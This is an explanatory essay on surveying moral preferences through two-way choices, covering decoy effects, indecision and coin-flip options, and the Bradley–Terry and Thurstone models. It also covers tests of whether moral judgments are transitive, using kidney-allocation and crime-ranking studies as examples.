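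The samples differ and the last one is small, so the table can't isolate the effect of wording. But support for ignoring gender falls by only 8 points from the first row to the last, while support for ignoring age falls by 36 and is no longer a majority. Most people in these samples seem not to want gender to count. On age, a researcher could report a majority either way by choosing which third option to offer.

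### Options that change the choice between the first two

Adding an option can also change how people choose between the original two. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) ask people to choose a rescue plan for a town after a hurricane. Plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. On average, A saves 10 people and B saves 9.9. One version adds a plan with a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B. Another adds a plan with a 25% chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than B. Nobody has a good reason to pick either added plan, so someone with a settled preference between A and B should give the same answer both times.

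Most of the 51 students did. But when they switched between A and B, they mostly chose the plan that the useless addition made look good. They did so in 84% of switches when the added plan was worse in one respect, and in 76% when it was worse in both. Psychologists call such an addition a *decoy*.

The effect is modest outside the rescue example. In the last experiment, 456 people faced a wider range of dilemmas, such as which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail. About 80% of their paired answers were consistent, roughly 10% switched towards the option that was similar to the decoy but better, and about 5% switched the other way. Telling people about decoys in advance made no difference. Two scenarios about buying from companies that treat their workers well had shown no decoy effect in an earlier experiment, where one option was far more popular than the other. After Hao and Lewis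 increased the price differences, both scenarios showed a strong effect. This suggests that decoys mainly move people who were close to undecided.

These results mean that when outcomes are evenly matched, some answers depend on which other options are shown. This complicates the proposal to ask people for the best of three outcomes, which would recover information that pairs can't. The results don't show that forced answers to two-option questions are wrong, because those questions have no decoy.

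Adding an option that people find attractive can change their choices more than adding a decoy, which almost nobody wants. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, cite an experiment by Di Nucci in which people became much less willing to divert a trolley onto one person once they could also sacrifice themselves. The added option doesn't weaken the case for saving five lives at the cost of one, but it may make people notice that they are asking a stranger to do what they would not.

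Choi and colleagues wrote or collected two additional options for each of 307 two-way dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the original options overlooked. People chose one of the additions about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking among four options. The reframed options got about 25%, no more than chance, while the compromises got 35% to 38%. This is reasonable evidence that people want a middle way, but thin evidence that they want the problem reframed. People rarely chose either addition in dilemmas about safety and security.

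A vote for a compromise also doesn't show which original option the person thinks is better. It only records what they think should be done when more options are available.

### What a coin flip means

The simplest way to let people avoid a choice is to offer them a coin flip. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. The other group of 62 could also flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

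Researchers usually treat such answers as ties and either drop them or count each as half a vote for each patient. Neither method reproduces the result from the forced group, which gave 83.4% of its votes to the more popular patients. In the other group, that share is 88.7% if the flips are dropped and 77.3% if they are split. To match the forced group, about 71% of the people who flipped would have to choose the more popular patient when forced, so it seems that many of them have a preference they would rather not act on. The study's significance test overstates how certain this is, because it treats the votes as independent although each person cast 15. Each question had the same winner in both groups, but in a closer contest the treatment of flips could decide the winner.

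On one question, 35 of the 62 people who were allowed to flip a coin did so, while 54 of the 60 who had to choose a patient chose the same one. McElfresh and colleagues describe a typical case of this kind, in which two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most flip a coin when they can. Forcing a choice here produces a near-unanimous verdict against anyone who drinks slightly more, even though most people would disregard the difference.

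People may flip for other reasons too, and the paper turns five of them into models. Each gives a patient a value and compares it with a threshold. A person flips the coin when:

- the two values are too close together;
- the two values are too far apart (an odd idea, which the researchers include for completeness);
- neither patient's value is high enough;
- both patients' values are high, so that both seem deserving;
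- neither patient is better on every feature.

Researchers can distinguish these reasons for flipping a coin by comparing responses to different pairs. Suppose one pair of patients has values of 3 and 2 and another has −2 and −3. The gap is 1 in both, so someone who flips only when patients are close will treat the pairs alike. With a threshold of 0, someone who flips when both patients seem deserving will flip only for the first pair, and someone who flips when neither is good enough will flip only for the second.

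To add noise, the models give each of the three answers a score. The probability of an answer is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all three answers. In the "too close" model, the score is *u*₁ − *u*₂ for choosing the first patient, *u*₂ − *u*₁ for choosing the second, and the threshold for flipping a coin.

McElfresh and colleagues fitted the models to 106 people who had each judged 40 random pairs and flipped at least once. "Too close", the usual reading of a tie, fitted best for 29 people, little more than a quarter of the group. "Both deserving" fitted best for 22, and a neural network with no theory of indecision fitted best for 30. Each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so individual labels deserve little weight, but it would be hard to argue that a tie means the same thing for everyone.

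The researchers also fitted these models to 132 people who weren't given the option to flip a coin. Both models based on the gap in values predicted the answers better than the standard model, and the researchers conclude that indecision models describe forced answers better as well. Their formulas suggest another explanation. If people who would have flipped think again until they lean one way, the coin's score drops out, and every model except the one about being better on every feature reduces to the standard one. The two gap models count the gap twice, once for each patient, so they allow sharper preferences within the same limits on the weights. That would explain why both got the same score on new answers, −0.47 (closer to zero is better), while the standard model and the other two all got about −0.55. If this is right, the better fit isn't evidence about indecision, and researchers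 who want to know why people hesitate have to let them answer that they are undecided.

### Separating conflict from indifference

Flanigan and Si distinguish two kinds of hesitation by adding up the evidence for each side before taking the difference. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.5 each to a patient's extra years of life and number of dependants. In one case, the first patient is ahead by 0.8 on years and the second by 0.7 on dependants, so the evidence is 0.40 for the first patient and 0.35 for the second. In another case, the first patient is ahead by 0.1 on years and the two are level on dependants, so the evidence is 0.05 for the first patient and 0 for the second, which gives the same difference of 0.05.

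The margin is 0.05 in both cases, but the totals are 0.75 and 0.05. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the margin, so it predicts the same split for both, about 62 to 38 at the noise level in the paper's simulations. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent if the total is below one threshold, and in conflict if the total is high enough but the margin, as a fraction of the total, is below a second threshold. With both thresholds at 0.25, the first case is a conflict and the second is indifference.

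The paper re-examines 20 interviews about kidney allocation and finds signs of indecision in 18, such as people going back and forth or correcting themselves. One person, who had to choose between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty more for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si tested the effect of forcing an answer by simulating people who weigh five features, then using the Bradley–Terry model to learn the weights from forced comparisons. When the simulated people were torn or indifferent, they tossed a coin, went by the most important feature that favoured a side, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The program's decisions were much better than its weights. On average, they lost 0.5% of the available value when people tossed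 a coin, 1.1% when people went by one feature, and 2.6% when people chose the candidate most like themselves. The worst single decisions lost 21%, 17% and 39%, respectively, of the most that any decision could lose. Forced answers may therefore be good enough for a rule that makes many small decisions, but they are a poor basis for telling the public how much people care about each feature, or for a rule where one terrible decision matters.

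Letting people report indecision made the estimated weights much more accurate. If someone can't choose between one more dependant and ten more years, the two must matter about equally to them, whereas an ordinary choice shows only which matters more. At medium thresholds, a program that used undecided answers got its total error in the weights, on a scale that goes up to 2, below 0.05 after about 25 questions and down to 0.014 after 100. The error after 100 questions was 0.16 for a program that received only forced answers, even though the people giving them resolved every doubt exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 for a program that threw undecided answers away. Offering separate buttons for conflict and indifference was hardly better than offering one.

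These conditions are favourable because the simulated people reported their indecision accurately. Real people might press the button to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The program also picked the most informative questions as it went along, so the benefit may be smaller when questions come at random.

People's indecision has proved difficult to predict. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained four language models on the kidney answers from the indecision study, using 30 answers from each of 132 people and testing on 10 more. The best model predicted 77% of forced answers, but only 66% of answers when people could also flip a coin. Before this training, none of the models chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but over 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where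 the person had flipped.

### Which format to use

A forced choice is reasonable when the rule has to pick someone, people accept that the feature may count, and the researcher only wants to know which way people lean. The number of lives at stake is a good candidate for this format, since it was the only feature where equal treatment was not the most popular answer.

For gender, race, status and anything else that people may consider irrelevant, researchers should first ask participants whether the rule should take it into account at all. The question should say what the rule will do instead, because "treat them equally" doesn't specify this. It is also worth giving half the sample a gentler wording and the other half a blunter one. If the majority answer differs between the two halves, as it might for age, researchers should report that people's answer depends on the wording.

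When the aim is to learn weights, one "can't decide" button is probably enough. Those answers need their own category in the data, because dropping them or splitting them evenly between the two options distorts the result. If the finished rule can pass hard cases to a person, it is worth having separate buttons for indifference and conflict, since indifference means either outcome is acceptable, while conflict is a good reason for someone to review the case. A follow-up question ("and if you had to choose?") also shows which option the respondent leans toward. Admitting doubt may affect the next answer, though, so a random part of the sample should get only the forced question for comparison.

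Compromises and other new courses of action belong in the survey only if the system following the rule could carry them out. If a car's brakes have failed, learning that most people would like it to stop doesn't help decide what it should do.

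## Fitting a score to each outcome: the Bradley–Terry model and its limits

Once people have answered, researchers need to turn a table of wins and losses into something more compact. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a positive number, its *strength*. The chance that someone chooses A over B is A's share of the two strengths combined:

P(A over B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, people choose A 75% of the time. Statisticians often take the natural logarithm of the strength and use that as the outcome's score, *u*. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then simply *u*(A) − *u*(B). Both versions make identical predictions. (The kidney "scores" of 0.236 and 0.103 are strengths.)

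### Two gaps that fix a third

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so each gap in score is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is then 2 ln 3 = ln 9, which gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A over C 90% of the time. The model's main attraction is that it can make this prediction before anyone has compared A with C, because it treats answers about some pairs as evidence about others.

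If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs. The first two pairs require a gap of 2.20 between A and C, and the third requires a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41. These people need not be irrational. A and B might differ in one respect and B and C in another, while A and C differ in both and are harder to compare.

Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition that the odds must multiply in this way for every three outcomes. Equivalently, the answers "A over B, B over C, C over A" must be as likely as the three opposite answers. In the example, the chance of the first set is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.225, while the chance of the opposite set is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.0375, one-sixth as large.

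The condition becomes harder to meet as outcomes are added. Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) that *n* outcomes have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own proportion, while the model has only *n* − 1 free scores. The eight kidney profiles have 28 proportions and 7 free scores. Thurstone's 19 offences have 171 proportions and 18 free scores, so the proportions must satisfy 153 independent constraints to fit the model exactly.

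### How the fitting works

Real counts never match any set of scores exactly, so researchers look for the strengths that make the observed answers most probable. If *w*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times people chose *i* over *j*, they maximise the log-likelihood:

sum over all *i* and *j* of *w*(*i*, *j*) × ln[*s*(*i*) / (*s*(*i*) + *s*(*j*))]

Zermelo found a simple way to do this, which starts with any strengths and updates them repeatedly. An outcome's new strength is its total wins divided by a sum with one term for each rival. Each term is the number of times the two met divided by their current combined strength.

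Freedman and colleagues give an example with three patients and 100 answers per pair. Patient *a* beats *b* 63 times and *c* 72 times, and *b* beats *c* 58 times, so the win totals are 135, 95 and 70. If all three strengths start at 1, each patient's sum is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, and dividing the win totals by it gives new strengths of 1.35, 0.95 and 0.70. The next round gives 1.46, 0.91 and 0.64. The strengths eventually settle at 1, 0.57 and 0.40, rescaled so that *a* has strength 1. These predict win rates of 64%, 71% and 59% for the three pairs, close to the observed 63%, 72% and 58%.

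Zermelo's method raises the likelihood at every step but can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) proves that Newman's faster variant reaches the same solution. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) finds that the variant converges when the program updates one strength at a time, but may never converge if the program updates them all at once, particularly when the answers are far from what the model assumes.

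The fitted scores make each outcome's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The fit therefore depends only on each outcome's win total and the number of times each pair was compared. Suppose a researcher changes one "A over B" to "B over A", one "B over C" to "C over B" and one "C over A" to "A over C". Each outcome loses one win and gains one, so the scores stay the same. Two crowds' answers can produce identical scores even if one crowd tends to favor A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other tends to favor the reverse of each.

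In the 75–75–60 example, if researchers ask about each pair equally often, the fitted model predicts 62%, 62% and 73%. Each prediction is off by 13 points, and the errors form a cycle, with people choosing A over B, B over C and C over A more often than the model predicts.

Hamilton and colleagues also defend ignoring the rest. Among all the probabilities that reproduce the win totals, those of the Bradley–Terry model have the highest entropy, which roughly means they add the fewest assumptions. This is a good reason to use the model to summarise win totals, but it isn't evidence that people choose the way the formula describes.

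### Undefeated outcomes

If an outcome wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score increases without limit. According to Fang and colleagues, L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists only if, however one divides the outcomes into two groups, some outcome in each group has beaten one in the other.

Moral questions can easily fail this test, because some comparisons are one-sided. Trynes (1993) asked 78 New Zealand students and army personnel to compare ten crimes, from murder to possessing cannabis. The study used Thurstone's method, which converts the proportion of people who chose one crime over another into a distance between the two, so a unanimous answer gives an infinite distance. So many of the proportions were 0 or 1 that Trynes used a version of the method designed for incomplete data. The Bradley–Terry model copes better with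 a unanimous pair, as long as the winner has lost to another item that has itself lost to the loser, either directly or through a chain of other items.

Researchers can also keep every score finite by adding a penalty for extreme scores or a prior distribution that makes them unlikely. But the size of an undefeated outcome's lead then depends on the penalty or prior. If all 78 people had put murder above every other crime, researchers could tell from the data that murder came first, but not how far ahead it was.

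### What unlimited answers leave open

Adding 10 to every score leaves every difference unchanged, so comparisons don't determine a zero point. Researchers choose one, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. Thurstone put zero at vagrancy, the offence his students judged least serious, but a score of zero doesn't mean they thought vagrancy was harmless. A scale of terrible outcomes could have the same scores as a scale of excellent ones.

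The unit of the scores is also arbitrary. One way to derive the model is to assume that a person's impression of each outcome is its true value plus a random error, and that the person picks the outcome with the higher impression. If the true values were twice as far apart and the errors twice as large, people would choose each outcome just as often. The scores therefore measure differences in value relative to the size of the errors, and no number of two-way choices can show how large the errors are.

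A third gap appears when some groups of outcomes are never compared with each other. Suppose one survey compares ways of dividing medicine, another compares ways of punishing fraud, and no question pairs the two. Adding the same number to every medicine score would fit the judgments equally well, so the data can't show whether the worst division of medicine is better or worse than the harshest punishment, even if one program scores both sets and prints a single list.

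A few questions connecting two groups of outcomes make it possible in principle to score them all on one scale, but the estimated gap between the groups may be imprecise. Suppose the only link is a comparison between one medicine outcome and one fraud outcome, on which 20 people split 14 to 6. The estimated gap is ln(14/6), or 0.85, with a standard error of 0.49, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.8. This uncertainty affects every comparison between the two groups, even if thousands of people have answered questions within each group. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimated scores become unstable when the comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) describes the network of compared pairs as critical to whether all the estimates converge on the true scores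 as the number of outcomes grows.

### Three readings of a large gap

If 90% of answers favour A over B, the fitted gap between their scores is ln 9, or about 2.20. One explanation is that everyone strongly prefers A but sometimes chooses B by mistake. Another is that nine people in ten slightly prefer A and report it reliably, while the tenth prefers B. A third is that everyone slightly prefers A, and the question is so clear that their answers nearly always reflect this.

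Asking the same people again would help identify the second case, because the same tenth of them would choose B each time. In the other two cases, the people choosing B would mostly change from one round to the next. Asking again can't distinguish the first case from the third, because both have the same ratio of preference to noise.

Noise may also differ between outcomes, and then gaps on one scale aren't comparable with each other. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens of increasing quality, A, B and C. Impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C one and a half times as much as those of B. The true distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, but the Bradley–Terry model would make the two gaps equal because people choose B over A and C over B equally often, 71% of the time.

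This is hard to detect from the third pair. With the unequal noise in the example, people would choose C over A about 84% of the time, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the other two pairs predicts 86%. A researcher would need well over a thousand answers to detect the difference. This is a concern for moral questions because an unfamiliar or contested act probably produces more varied impressions than a familiar one.

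### When the model can represent the data

Pukdee and colleagues describe when the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. If each comparison comes from drawing a winner from one bag of outcomes and, independently, a loser from another, the model always fits. An outcome's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Conversely, whenever the model fits, there are two bags that would give the same win proportions for every pair of outcomes.

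They conclude that the model may not suit data in which the winner and loser are closely linked, for example because someone made the better reply by editing the worse one. In moral surveys, researchers often create this link deliberately, as in the Moral Machine's matched gender dilemmas. But the link is only a warning sign, because it may come entirely from how the researcher paired the outcomes, in which case scores could still fit every proportion perfectly.

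When no scores fit, the procedure still returns some. For a pair where the true proportion is *q* and the model predicts *p*, the mismatch is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)],

which is zero if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. With unlimited data, the fit minimises the average of this quantity, weighted by how often people judged each pair.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 items. In one version the true proportions fitted the model. In the other, the researchers altered the proportions so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the closest scores the same. As the number of answers rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same target in both versions, so their convergence did not show whether the model fitted. The average error in the predicted proportions fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first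 version, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second.

### The same judgments, a different winner

The weighting matters most when the judgments form a cycle. Suppose 65% of people choose A over B, 65% choose B over C and 65% choose C over A. The table shows the fitted scores for four surveys of this population, which differ only in how often each pair appears.

| Questions on A–B | Questions on B–C | Questions on C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
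|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |

If the survey includes few comparisons between A and C, the scores mostly reflect the other two pairs, and A ranks first. The model predicts that people choose A over C 72% of the time, when only 35% do, but this error has little effect on the fit because the pair rarely comes up. If the survey instead includes few comparisons between B and C, C ranks first, even though people's judgments are the same. Multiplying every count by a million would not change the scores in either case.

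Asking about all three pairs equally often doesn't solve the problem. All three outcomes then get the same score, as they would if people were evenly split on every pair, so the scores don't show that nearly two-thirds of people agree on each question.

The number of times each pair is compared can change the order even when the majorities don't form a cycle. In the 75–75–60 example, most people choose A over both B and C, and most choose B over C, so A is the obvious winner. But if a survey includes 100 comparisons of A and B and 1,000 of each other pair, the fit puts B first. It predicts that only 41% of people choose A over B, when 75% do. The evidence about A and B comes mainly from how each does against C, and B beats C by more than A does.

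Researchers rarely choose a survey's mix of pairs deliberately. Random generation makes some kinds of pair common, and a program that picks the most informative next question will concentrate on some pairs. According to Fang and colleagues, statistical work on the model often assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the scores, and such a program breaks that assumption. An uneven mix only makes some scores less precise if the model fits, but it also affects the ranking if the model doesn't fit. Researchers should therefore publish the count and the observed proportion for every pair beside the model's prediction.

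### From kidney judgments to a working program

The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues avoided an uneven mix by having every participant judge every pair. It was an early attempt to carry people's judgments from a survey through to an algorithm's decisions. To choose which features to include, the researchers first asked 100 people to each name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age received 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health behaviours such as diet and drug use received 53 and 5, and general health 44 and 9. The researchers dropped everything below these three, including whether a patient had dependants (18 and 5).

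The table shows how the resulting eight patients fared.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no other illness | 94% | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no other illness | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, no other illness | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
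| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no other illness | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The model's predicted chances of the first patient winning against each of the other seven range from 81% to 99.7%. They average 94%, which matches the share of comparisons that patient actually won.

The patients are in the same order in both columns because every pair came up equally often, and under that design a higher score always goes with a higher share of wins. Counting wins would therefore have given the same ranking, and the model added only the sizes of the gaps between patients.

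In the study's other version, which has separate effects for age, drinking and cancer, the printed strengths reverse some of this order. A young heavy drinker has a strength of 0.291 and a young light drinker with cancer has 0.132, although people clearly favoured the second. The table seems to contain a mistake. When effects add on the score scale, strengths multiply, so a young heavy drinker with cancer should have 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038. The table lists 0.089 for that patient and 0.038 for the healthy old light drinker.

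Swapping three neighbouring pairs of entries makes all the products correct and restores the order of the direct version. With those swaps, being 70 multiplies a patient's strength by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. The resulting strengths are close to the direct ones, so three effects describe these eight patients almost as well as seven free scores do. This possible error didn't affect the simulations, because they used the direct strengths.

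To break ties between equally large sets of transplants, the matching program runs a second search for the highest total strength. Adding strengths is a further choice that the survey answers don't determine, since scores (the logarithms of strengths) describe them equally well. Suppose two solutions each help two patients. One helps the first and last patients in the table, with a total strength of 1.003, and the other helps two patients of the second kind, with a total of 0.473. The program chooses the first solution. If it added scores instead, the totals would be −5.89 and −2.89, and it would choose the second. Ties of this kind were presumably rare or unimportant in the researchers' simulations, since they found that even nearly equal weights gave almost the same matches.

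Each of the 20 simulation runs covered five years of daily matching. The new priorities mainly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Favoured patients in this group did much better than before, and the others did much worse. Patients in easier pairs received kidneys at about the same high rate as under the old program, whatever their age or drinking habits.

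### Thurstone's alternative

In Thurstone's model, people also compare two noisy impressions, but the noise has a normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues explain the difference by how impressions form. If an impression is the average of many small influences, the noise is normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the largest of many influences, the noise usually has a Gumbel distribution and the Bradley–Terry model follows. Nobody is likely to know which explanation is true of a moral judgment, but it makes little difference to the predictions. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the simplest form of Thurstone's model predicts that they will choose A over C 91% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 90%.

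Thurstone's fuller versions let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, so a researcher can learn which outcomes people's impressions vary on most. Thurstone counts 2*n* − 2 unknowns for *n* outcomes in the version with independent noise, twice as many as in the Bradley–Terry model, and solving for them requires at least four outcomes.

In his study of offences, Thurstone first placed them on a scale by assuming that all had equal noise, then estimated the noise for each one separately. Impressions of forgery varied more than impressions of seduction (0.613 against 0.438 on his scale). From these figures and the distance between the two offences, he calculated that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. A few of his predictions for other pairs were off by 8 or 9 percentage points. He considered the match as close as one could expect from 266 people. That is slightly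 generous, since an error of that size is nearly three standard errors.

Even the fullest version of Thurstone's model can't produce the 75–75–60 pattern. In the model, the distance between two outcomes equals the typical size of the noise in their difference times a number that depends on the proportion who prefer one to the other. The noise in A–C can't exceed the noise in A–B plus the noise in B–C. So if 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, at least 75% must prefer A to C. The model also rules out cycles, because in it the majority always favours the outcome with the higher average impression.

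### Models that allow cycles

The simplest way to allow a cycle among three outcomes is to add one number, *k*, to the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A. For the 65% cycle, all three scores are equal and *k* is 0.62. For the 75–75–60 pattern, the scores are 0.50, 0 and −0.50, and *k* is 0.60. Both fits are perfect, but only because the model now has three free numbers for three proportions. The model still separates the part of the answers that a ranking can express from the part that it can't. In the second example, the circular part, *k*, is larger than the 0.50 gap between adjacent scores.

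With eight outcomes, a complete description would need 21 such numbers in addition to the seven scores. It would fit any data but predict nothing about unjudged pairs. Fang and colleagues describe recent models that avoid this by assuming the table of proportions has some simpler structure and using that structure to fill in missing pairs. These models can represent cycles and still generalise, but only if the assumed structure is right. They also need more data than a model with one score per outcome.

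Mixture models instead divide people into groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, so a majority cycle can appear even though no group has one. This describes disagreement more accurately than a single set of scores does, but pooled comparisons may not reveal the groups. Fang and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Xia that different mixtures can generate the same data. With two groups, however, if there are at least five outcomes and every pair is compared, the proportions favoring each outcome in each pair determine the mixture except in unusual cases.

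Researchers can also skip the model and rank outcomes by their share of wins. This takes almost no computation and doesn't assume that scores exist, but it ignores indirect comparisons. Outcomes that were compared mostly with weak alternatives will therefore rank too high, which a fitted model would correct.

For most surveys it makes sense to fit the Bradley–Terry model first and look at where its predictions miss. If the misses form cycles, and a test shows that they aren't just noise, that is a reason to try a richer model. A model that allows cycles can predict more accurately what people will say about each pair. But it won't supply a ranking, so a program that has to choose who gets a kidney would still need a rule for breaking the cycle.

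## Testing whether the judgments form an order: intransitivity in moral data

A majority cycle can come from careless answers, from one person who sees the question differently on different days, or from people who disagree with each other, so it doesn't show that anyone's moral views are cyclic. Sometimes it does come from a person who would give the same cyclic answers every time. Researchers need to tell these cases apart before deciding what to do about a cycle, because only the last case has no ranking behind the answers.

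### Four sources of a cycle

Suppose a health service has three plans, A, B and C, for sharing out a scarce drug. Plan A saves the most lives, followed by B and then C. Plan B treats the sickest patients best, followed by C and then A. Plan C makes people's chances most equal, followed by A and then B.

Majority judgments can form a cycle even when every person has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of the public cares only about lives and ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst. Another third cares only about the sickest and ranks them B, C, A, and the last third cares only about equal chances and ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the public then prefers A to B, two-thirds prefers B to C, and two-thirds prefers C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and picking a winner from such a cycle is a problem for voting rules.

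Imagine one person who sees the point of all three considerations and answers according to whichever is on her mind that day. Her answers on any single day fit a ranking, but over many weeks she also prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Flanigan and Si model people in roughly this way, as holding several "priorities" that each rank all the possible decision rules. This person's answers may also shift with her guesses about what the rule does in other cases.

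Someone else might use all three considerations every time and choose the plan that does better on more of them. A beats B on lives and equal chances, B beats C on lives and the sickest, and C beats A on the sickest and equal chances. His answers will form this same cycle every time, so repeating the questions won't produce a ranking.

Noise can produce a cycle too. If someone with a fixed ranking makes a mistake on one answer in ten, their three answers comparing any three outcomes will form a cycle 9% of the time. Seven outcomes make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, so on average about three of those groups will be cyclic. If every answer were a coin toss, about nine would be, and the most possible is 14. A count of cycles therefore means little until we know how often the person makes mistakes.

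### What the percentages can rule out

The oldest test checks whether the majority answers form an order, a condition called *weak stochastic transitivity*. A group whose members disagree can fail it, and so can a person who changes her mind from day to day, so failure does not show that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

A better test for those two cases asks whether the answers could come from a *random utility model*, in which each answer comes from some transitive ranking, drawn at random from a fixed mixture. Consider the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". They can't all be true in a ranking, because that would be a cycle. They can't all be false either, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking (without ties) therefore makes one or two of them true, and any mixture of rankings must satisfy

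1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

If each majority in a cycle is 65%, the three sum to 1.95, and a mixture of rankings can produce them. For example, 95% of the draws could come equally from ABC, BCA and CAB, and 5% equally from their reversals. If each majority is 70%, the sum is 2.10 and no mixture of rankings works. In that case, if nobody makes mistakes, at least 10% of the answer patterns must be real cycles, because a cyclic pattern can match all three majorities but a transitive one can match at most two.

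Checking this condition for every group of three is enough only when there are five or fewer outcomes. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had seven in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, so they used a computer to search for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the percentages.

Percentages alone can still make a transitive person look intransitive, or the reverse. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives an example of a person who always ranks X above Y above Z, but makes mistakes 10% of the time on two of the questions and 30% of the time on Z against X. This person chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and Z over X 30% of the time. As proportions, these total 2.10, so the person fails the test despite having transitive preferences. In another example, a person holds a cycle a third of the time,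 the opposite cycle a third of the time, and the ranking XYZ the rest of the time. The opposite cycles cancel, leaving percentages of 67, 67 and 33. These pass both tests, although the person's preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

### Asking the same question twice

Birnbaum's solution is to ask each question twice in a short session, mixed in with others, and treat any change of answer as a mistake. Suppose a person truly prefers X with probability *p* and gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Then

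P(chooses X both times) = *p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*²

P(gives different answers) = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

The second formula doesn't contain *p*, so it gives the error rate without assuming anything about what the person prefers. If 18% of repeated answers differ, the error rate is 10%. By repeating all three questions over many sessions, a researcher can estimate how often the person's true preferences form each of the eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles. This method assumes that people don't change their minds within a session.

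Birnbaum tried this with gambles designed to produce cycles. One set included X, which pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y, which always pays £10, and Z, which pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. X has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Y, Y has a two-thirds chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a five-ninths chance of paying more than X. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each of 22 people answered every question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence of changing their preferences between sessions.

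Cycles can also come from ignoring small differences, as the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969. In a hypothetical moral version, someone allocating a kidney chooses the patient expected to live longer, unless the difference is three years or less, in which case the patient with more dependants gets it. The first patient is expected to live 14 years and has no dependants, the second 12 years with one dependant, and the third 10 years with two. The second patient is chosen over the first, and the third over the second, because they have more dependants, but the first is chosen over the third because of the four-year difference in life expectancy.

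Researchers still disagree about how often people's preferences are really intransitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reported in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that mixtures of transitive rankings could explain the data from many studies designed to produce cycles. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications using two models that can generate cycles. Of the people about whom the models made predictions, two-thirds were best fit by a version that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity.

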